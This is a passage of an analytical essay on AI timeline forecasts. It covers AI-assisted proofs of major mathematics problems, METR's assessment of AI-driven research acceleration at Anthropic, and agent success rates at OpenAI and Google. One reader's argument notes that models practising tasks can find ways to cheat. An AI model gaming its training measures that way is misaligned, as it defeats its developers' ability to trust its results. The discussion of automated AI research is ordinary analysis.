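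The choice of questions also affects who looks accurate. Like bettors, contest organisers prefer results that are easy to check, which favours tasks that AI companies can train for. They also tend to pick tests that AI has barely begun to solve, where scores have the most room to rise. The milestones in the 2016 survey that came later than predicted included folding laundry, telephone banking and playing StarCraft. The sceptics might have looked much better in a contest with more questions about robots, customer service and household chores.

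All this makes it risky to correct a late forecast by just moving it earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus once put a simple form of general AI in 2055. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, they moved the date to 2033, then pushed it about 15 years later, then brought it forward again in 2022 after papers that mostly confirmed existing trends. In November 2026, Mowshowitz warned on thezvi against overreacting in a similar way by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

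Adjusting experts' dates for bias also risks correcting the same error twice. Alexander argued in 2023 that surveyed experts and forecasters already think about their own biases, so a reader who adjusts their date is replacing a considered guess with a hasty one. His argument looks weaker after three more years of mostly one-sided misses, but it has some force for recent forecasts. When LEAP's experts chose 2050 in the spring of 2026, they could already see how far AI had exceeded many of the panel's 2025 forecasts. Their date may include some allowance for this, but nobody outside the panel knows how much.

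The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%. The results should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about the more distant future.

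## How reliable is the judgement that a problem will take decades?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but we can check similar, smaller-scale judgements about mathematics. In 2024 and 2025, AI researchers and forecasters estimated when AI would solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Many expected it to take decades, but AI solved several of them in the autumn of 2026.

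Most of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this rank was about 2054, according to Todd. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its expert panel, surveyed in August and September 2025, gave a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. For 2040, the top quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less. Todd, who usually expected faster progress than the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

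### Five results in three months

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Open for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | About 90 years | Smooth flows can break down |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | About 25 years | False |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | 35 years | True in every dimension |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | True |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Over 40 years | False |

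Navier–Stokes and Riemann are Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an unreleased model's proof that some flows do not. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

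The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that the time a computer needs to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm on 16 October. The company checked the proof the next day in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day as OpenAI.

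OpenAI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can concentrate. The proof settles the related Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof a day later.

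Two weeks after that, OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Stretching such a space into an ordinary sphere always leaves creases. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) says that John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, and that the four-dimensional case was the last major one still open.

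### How badly the forecasts missed

A single early solution would not have discredited the survey. If AI had the same chance of success every year, a median wait of 29 years would still imply about a 4% chance of success within the first 21 months, which is when the Navier–Stokes proof arrived.

Forecasts made after September are harder to excuse. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Alpöge published such a proof less than eleven weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof.

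Still, all five results follow from AI's general improvement at mathematics, so the table does not show five separate mistakes. Some problems also remain unsolved. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and P versus NP is still open. But the company soon moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, so this was not a long test.

LEAP's low figure for 2027 is more defensible than it looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Mayland put the chance at 2% by 2027, 40% by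 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2% may well prove right, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

Many of LEAP's low forecasters made the same point about the rules. They were partly predicting how fast a committee works, just as anyone answering the panel's AGI question is partly predicting how fast panellists will change their minds. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey had no such waiting period to consider, so they misjudged AI itself when they gave a date of 2054.

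Mayland's higher figure for 2030 came mostly from a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited this remark, while those who gave low ones ignored it or discounted it as company talk. One expert instead quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was closer to the truth, although a rival company solved the problem first, about two months after his deadline.

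### Why the estimates were too long

Forecasters who expected a long wait had sensible reasons. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that a Millennium problem can take up entire careers, whereas a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon. Others noted that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Mayland estimated that the problems were about a century old on average.

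All these figures measure difficulty in calendar years of human effort, and few people work on any one problem. OpenAI's successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 work years of 2,000 hours each. Fifteen specialists working full time would need 29 years to match that, which happens to be the median wait in the survey.

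The comparison is crude because an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, the group reached its full size only in the final stage, and people can't divide a proof into 10,000 equal parts. But it shows how a company with enough computing power can solve in days a problem that would take the people who study it decades.

The agents also didn't have to agree on one approach. OpenAI told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. If each attempt has a chance *s* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

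P = 1 − (1 − s)^N

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A mathematician who spends ten years on each attempt can't make 1,000 of them. Copies of one model share many blind spots, so their attempts aren't independent and the real gain is smaller than this calculation suggests. OpenAI's staff tried to reduce this problem by encouraging different approaches and then passing the most useful ideas between groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

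Wide knowledge of the literature also helped. A hard problem may be solved by combining old ideas that no single person knows, though several of LEAP's low forecasters thought that a Millennium problem would need new concepts, which they believed current AI could not produce. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof used many ideas that people "had toyed with" but never put together. Mathematicians also value AI's wide knowledge in their own work. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a graduate student says that to learn a technique from an unfamiliar field, he once had to read a 500-page textbook that might turn out to be useless. AI now points him to the relevant results.

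This can't be the whole explanation, because Keating's first impression was that the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is quite different. Mathematicians haven't yet worked out how many of the proof's ideas are new.

Finally, a computer can check a proof. OpenAI took 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes argument into Lean and verify it. When checking is that quick, a company can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures without having an expert read them. It can also train models by rewarding correct proofs. LEAP forecasters who gave high estimates often mentioned this advantage. One who gave a low estimate doubted that such training could take a model beyond human experts, because someone has to create problems with a suitable reward. That was a real difficulty in 2025, but the objection provided little basis for estimating how long it would last.

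Todd's 7% forecast was too low partly because Todd expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

Estimates of how long a problem will take can also be too high for a reason unrelated to AI. Researchers may be trying to prove a statement that is false, and they will never succeed however long they work on it. Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it, so few people had much reason to look for the algorithm that refutes it. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis publicly, told AFP that he felt vindicated.

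The Riemann hypothesis may be another case. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft of a 900-page proof, written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, guesses of 2050 were too late even without AI.

People also contributed to the AI results. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that the computing cost millions of dollars, about 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results. The company started only because it had heard a rumour that someone else had solved two Millennium problems. When AI solves a problem therefore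 depends partly on when someone decides to pay for the attempt, and specialists in the problem have no special knowledge of that.

### Cars, robots and medicines

Optimists have been wrong in other fields, such as self-driving cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road by the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service without safety drivers near Phoenix in 2020, so Brin's forecast for the technology was only about three years too early. He was much further off about its use by ordinary people, since driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024.

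Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to prove that a car is safe. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is e^(−λm). This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/λ, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

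Ten thousand cars could cover the distance in about 46 days, so parallel trials help here too. But a company can copy an AI agent almost instantly, whereas it has to buy each car and get permission to run it.

Mayland expects this kind of friction to continue. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and meet new regulations each time. He assumed that the share would double each year from 0.27%, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. A single year without growth after an accident would halve Mayland's figure for 2030.

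Household robots have been slow to develop for a different reason, a shortage of training data. AI Impacts' 2016 survey respondents expected a robot to fold laundry by about 2022, which proved too early. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands grip a shirt or how much force a drawer needs. Robots have to collect much of this data by trial and error, which is slow and may break things. Simulations are faster but reproduce soft or slippery objects poorly.

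In medicine, progress depends heavily on how long it takes to test treatments in people. Bringing a new drug to market typically takes 10 to 15 years (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, reports that 80 to 90% of AI-designed drugs pass the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65% of other drugs. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, about 40% of both kinds succeed. Overall, the share of candidates that reach the market might rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. The same number of trials would then produce about twice as many new drugs, but each drug would still take years to test.

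LEAP's forecasts reflect this delay. Experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters, who are usually more cautious about AI than experts, expected 45% in 2040.

The history of vaccines shows how long the wait for one can last and how much people can shorten it. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine against the virus that causes AIDS ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later there was still no approved vaccine. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and production took almost all of that time, even though Moderna overlapped stages that usually follow one another and made doses before it knew whether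 they worked.

| Problem | How people check an attempt | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Open conjecture | A computer verifies the proof in hours | Computing power and the ability of the model |
| Driverless taxi | Millions of miles on real roads | Safety evidence, vehicles and permits |
| Household robot | Trials with real objects in varied homes | Scarce data and the speed of physical trials |
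| New drug | Trials in people | Recruiting patients, waiting for effects and approval |

Mathematics is therefore an extreme case, and even there the slow part may come after a problem is solved. The Clay institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and its president has told the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

The results in mathematics should reduce a forecaster's trust in a late date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) more than in a late date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Much of the work needed for SAR consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, although some of it, such as choosing good projects, is harder to check, and large training runs take months. HLMI also includes physical tasks such as folding laundry and performing surgery.

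### Taking apart "ten years away"

A specialist who says that a problem is ten years away may have a plan with ten years of known work in it. Or nobody may know how to solve the problem, and "ten years" means roughly even odds of a solution by then, which is about a 7% chance of finding the key insight each year. It helps to ask what the specialist will have finished in three years, because people can usually answer that if they have a plan but not if they are waiting for an insight.

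The distinction matters more if AI speeds up the work. Suppose the pace starts at today's level and doubles every *D* years. By time *t*, the field will have done as much work as it would have done at today's pace in

E = (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

years. If the pace doubles every two years, three calendar years contain 5.3 years of work. The planned project is then just over half finished, with almost no chance of being complete. But the insight has about a 32% chance of having arrived, up from 20% without the speed-up. A 7% chance per year of ordinary work has had 5.3 years to come up instead of three.

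To find when *W* years of planned work will be done, set E equal to W and solve for the time:

t = D × log2(1 + W × ln 2 / D)

For ten years of work and a pace that doubles every two years, the answer is 4.3 years.

This assumes that AI can speed up everything, so the next step is to separate out the parts of the problem that it can't speed up, such as waiting for a patient's response, building a factory or obtaining a permit. If these parts take three of the ten years and come last, as trials do after a drug is designed, the other seven years of work take 3.6 years and the total is 6.6 years.

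| Pace of the work that AI can speed up | All ten years | Seven of the ten | Three of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.0 years | 5.5 years | 8.6 years |
| Doubles every two years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | 9.1 years |
| Doubles every four years | 5.8 years | 7.6 years | 9.4 years |
| Stays the same | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

If AI can speed up only three of the ten years of work, even doubling the pace of that part every year saves less than a year and a half. For such problems, knowing which steps AI can't speed up matters far more than knowing how fast AI improves.

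The order of the steps also affects the total time. If the pace doubles every two years, doing the three fixed years of work first cuts the total from 6.6 years to 4.8, because AI improves in the meantime. If the fixed steps can run alongside the rest, the total is 3.6 years. A researcher who expects AI to improve quickly should therefore start the fixed steps early, for example by recruiting patients or collecting physical data before the theory is ready.

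The doubling time is the least well-supported number in this calculation, since researchers have measured it in few fields. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The survey measured only expectations, since the discoveries were imagined. A forecaster also has to check whether a specialist's estimate of "ten years" already allows for better AI, because if it does, applying the formula would count the same improvement twice.

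### Plans that run late

The calculation also relies on the estimate of ten years of work, and people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even their average estimate for if everything went as badly as possible, 49 days, was too short. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

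Experience of similar projects doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a team that took eight years to write a school textbook. Its members had all estimated between one and a half and two and a half years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use it.

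Large projects run late as well. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023) report in *How Big Things Get Done* that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in their database met both their budget and their schedule.

The students and the textbook team underestimated how long their work would take because their plans left out the things that might go wrong. In mathematics, people made the opposite error and expected far too long a wait. Nobody had a plan for the Riemann hypothesis, so forecasters relied on how long it had already gone unsolved. An estimate based on a plan probably needs lengthening, while one made without a plan needs a wider range, with more weight on early dates if computers can check the answers.

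The corrections for overruns and for AI speedup can nearly cancel. Suppose ten years of planned work runs over by the same proportion as the students' theses, to 16.4 years. If AI can speed up all of it and the pace doubles every two years, the work takes 5.5 years instead of the 4.3 it would take without the overrun. But if AI can't speed up three-tenths of the work and that part comes last, the overrun lengthens that part from three years to 4.9 and the total from 6.6 years to about 9.5, close to the specialist's original estimate of ten.

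## Does AI now speed up its own development, and does progress carry over to real work?

The calculations for ten-year problems assumed a speed-up from AI. People have begun to measure this speed-up in AI research, where it matters most because faster research brings every later milestone closer.

Most forecasts that AI will arrive late assume that research will continue at roughly the pace people have set so far. Hanson's percentages and Cotra's model both assume this, and Erdil's 2025 essay extrapolated growth from years when people did nearly all the research. Surveyed researchers give only a date, so nobody can tell how much speed-up they allowed for.

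Suppose the remaining work would take 24 years at the old pace and finish in 2050. If the pace doubles and stays there, the work takes 12 years and finishes in 2038. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every two years, the work takes less than five years and finishes in 2031. Both earlier dates assume that AI can speed up all of the work. Someone who forecasts a late date can accept that AI has sped up research, but a speed-up that keeps growing is very hard to reconcile with a date in the 2050s.

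### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staffing data and about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the models itself.

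The published part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models strengthen this result. They finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz explains on thezvi that without them, one could argue that the Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

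Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The benchmark scores alone are stronger evidence of some speed-up than of a doubling. METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals.

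The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, using a different method. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord's point that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. The two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration, but it is still a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole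 industry.

METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The timing fits that guess, because the slope steepened at around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The 80% estimate is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

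Readers can't check METR's reasoning for the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

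Anthropic told the public less than its own data supported, even though a company about to sell shares might want to appear to be progressing quickly. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

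The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, or more. It sped up more in mathematics, where AI began to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, even though its benchmark scores were not rising much faster at the time.

### Faster staff and faster progress

In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, it had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate in the spring that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor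 of about 1.6, while Anthropic's staff were reporting an average of 4.

Even if the staff are right, models don't improve 12 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from training compute, which AI assistance has not made grow faster, and partly from better software. If compute supplies a share *s* of normal progress, then doubling the total requires software to improve faster by a factor of

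m = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if compute accounts for a third of progress and 3 if it accounts for half, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same compute, doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but allows that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

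The estimate is close to the staff's own 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra's range before the last step was already 4 to 9, and the last step is a rough guess. If we replace the full doubling with the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, the first two steps give about 4 to 6. That is still far more than 1.7, which is why the AI Futures Project treated METR's estimate as such important news.

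Answers from OpenAI's staff imply a much smaller gain. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

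People may be reluctant to say they would give up colleagues, and some may have assumed they would keep older agents. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better. But these explanations would have to account for a sixfold difference between 1.7 and Cotra's ten. Asking people to choose between agents and colleagues is probably a better test than asking how productive they feel.

### From mathematics to AI research

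Dwarkesh Patel was one of the best-known people arguing, like Karpathy, that current models lack a basic ability to learn on the job. For about a year and a half before changing his mind in November, he gave this as a reason AI would not soon replace office workers.

Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel still believes that models can't learn on the job, but no longer thinks people have to solve that problem. AI might automate AI research first, and the automated researchers could then work out how to make models learn on the job.

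In mathematics, AI solved problems by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from distant fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards these strengths just as much, perhaps more. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use it without understanding why it works.

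Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already found that attention, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, made training easier to run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. If other useful combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered, AI that tries thousands of combinations could find some quickly.

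Ord objects that AI has produced proofs but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. That is a strong reply for mathematics, but AI research also depends on deciding which experiments to run. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one specialist expected this advantage to be temporary and was unsure how long it would last. Staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although another specialist, who works on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said an agent had suggested important ideas.

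In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who used AI every day in an ordinary job and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including video editing, but argues that it needs to excel only at AI research, because better training methods improve many abilities at once. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so research would have to run roughly six times as fast as its average over that period, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace.

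Another reader, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part is creating the measure, because someone has to turn a vague goal into tasks that a model can practise without finding a way to cheat. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods they developed on narrow tests have also worked widely. For example, they built the transformer for translation, and it now generates images too.

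OpenAI's records support Wu on one point. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models, which is much of the work Wu describes. If that work remains hard to automate, people will spend more of their time on it, and it will increasingly limit the pace of research.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in law or medicine. Automated researchers could plausibly take over that work. The study shows less about abilities that models acquire by practising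 difficult tasks, because people still have to design many of those tasks.

### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

METR's longest time horizons now exceed a working day, but agents inside AI companies are reliable only on much shorter tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from the companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague assignments and faulty tools. METR's benchmark trend implies horizons 33 to 41 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours.

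Some gap was predictable, since someone who already knows a project might finish a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. That leaves a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work.

A constant gap would delay progress without stopping it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because from June to October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

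OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table comes from fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
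|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both Naam and the forecasters who rely on METR's trend can therefore find support in the same data. At a 50% success rate, ability on real tasks grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it hardly grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extrapolating the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, though the October figure matches Naam's.

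One possible explanation is that agents fail some assignments for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions. If 15% of assignments fail that way, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment for such failures did not change the main conclusions, but any remaining failures would affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one.

Usage data is also harder to compare over time than benchmark results, because the tasks change. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which holds down the measured success rate even when ability is rising fast. Researchers may also avoid assigning tasks that seem hopeless, which pushes the rate up. OpenAI warns that its figures partly reflect such changes. Repeating a fixed set of real assignments with each new model would provide much better evidence.

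A success rate also doesn't show how much time an agent saves. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a person can spot the failures quickly, since it can work on several tasks at once. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. OpenAI also says that people can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

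Naam's and METR's findings can both be correct. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant doesn't need to work alone for six hours. Naam's data is therefore weak evidence against the speed-up METR measured. It is much stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, because an SAR would need to finish long projects without people to catch its mistakes.

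### The limit set by experiments

An idea for training AI, unlike a proof, usually has to be tested on expensive chips. Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments, but the company still has to find the computing power to run them.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Under Cotra's assumption, faster researchers always help, because they can choose better experiments and get more from each one. A less favourable assumption is that half the time in every project goes to waiting for computing power, and that better thinking can't shorten the wait. If AI speeds up the other half by a factor *k*, the whole project speeds up by

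1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

which can never exceed 2. The table compares the two with the amount of computing power held fixed.

| Speed-up of researchers' own work | Research speed-up, Cotra's assumption | Research speed-up, half the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

The two assumptions give similar results while AI is only moderately helpful but very different results later, so today's speed-up is limited evidence about what will happen once AI does nearly all the research.

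METR's central estimate already counts against the less favourable assumption if the estimate is right and AI causes the whole acceleration. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is above the ceiling of 2. But if overall progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, software needs to improve only about 1.5 times as fast, which is under the ceiling. Faster growth in experiment compute could also explain part of a larger acceleration. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but that the company had also given them more computing power.

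The trade-offs that OpenAI's staff named give another rough estimate of how much computing power matters relative to labour. If losing 40% of their headcount would hurt as much as losing 30% of their computing power, a model like Cotra's would give computing power a weight of about 0.6 and labour 0.4, close to Cotra's equal weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agents speed up the team's research by about 23%.

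METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details. The finding is modest evidence against such an obstacle in 2027 and weak evidence about 2030.

OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of how much researchers use agents, because research has many possible bottlenecks. As AI removes some, the rest take up a larger share of the time.

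### What Kokotajlo and Erdil still dispute

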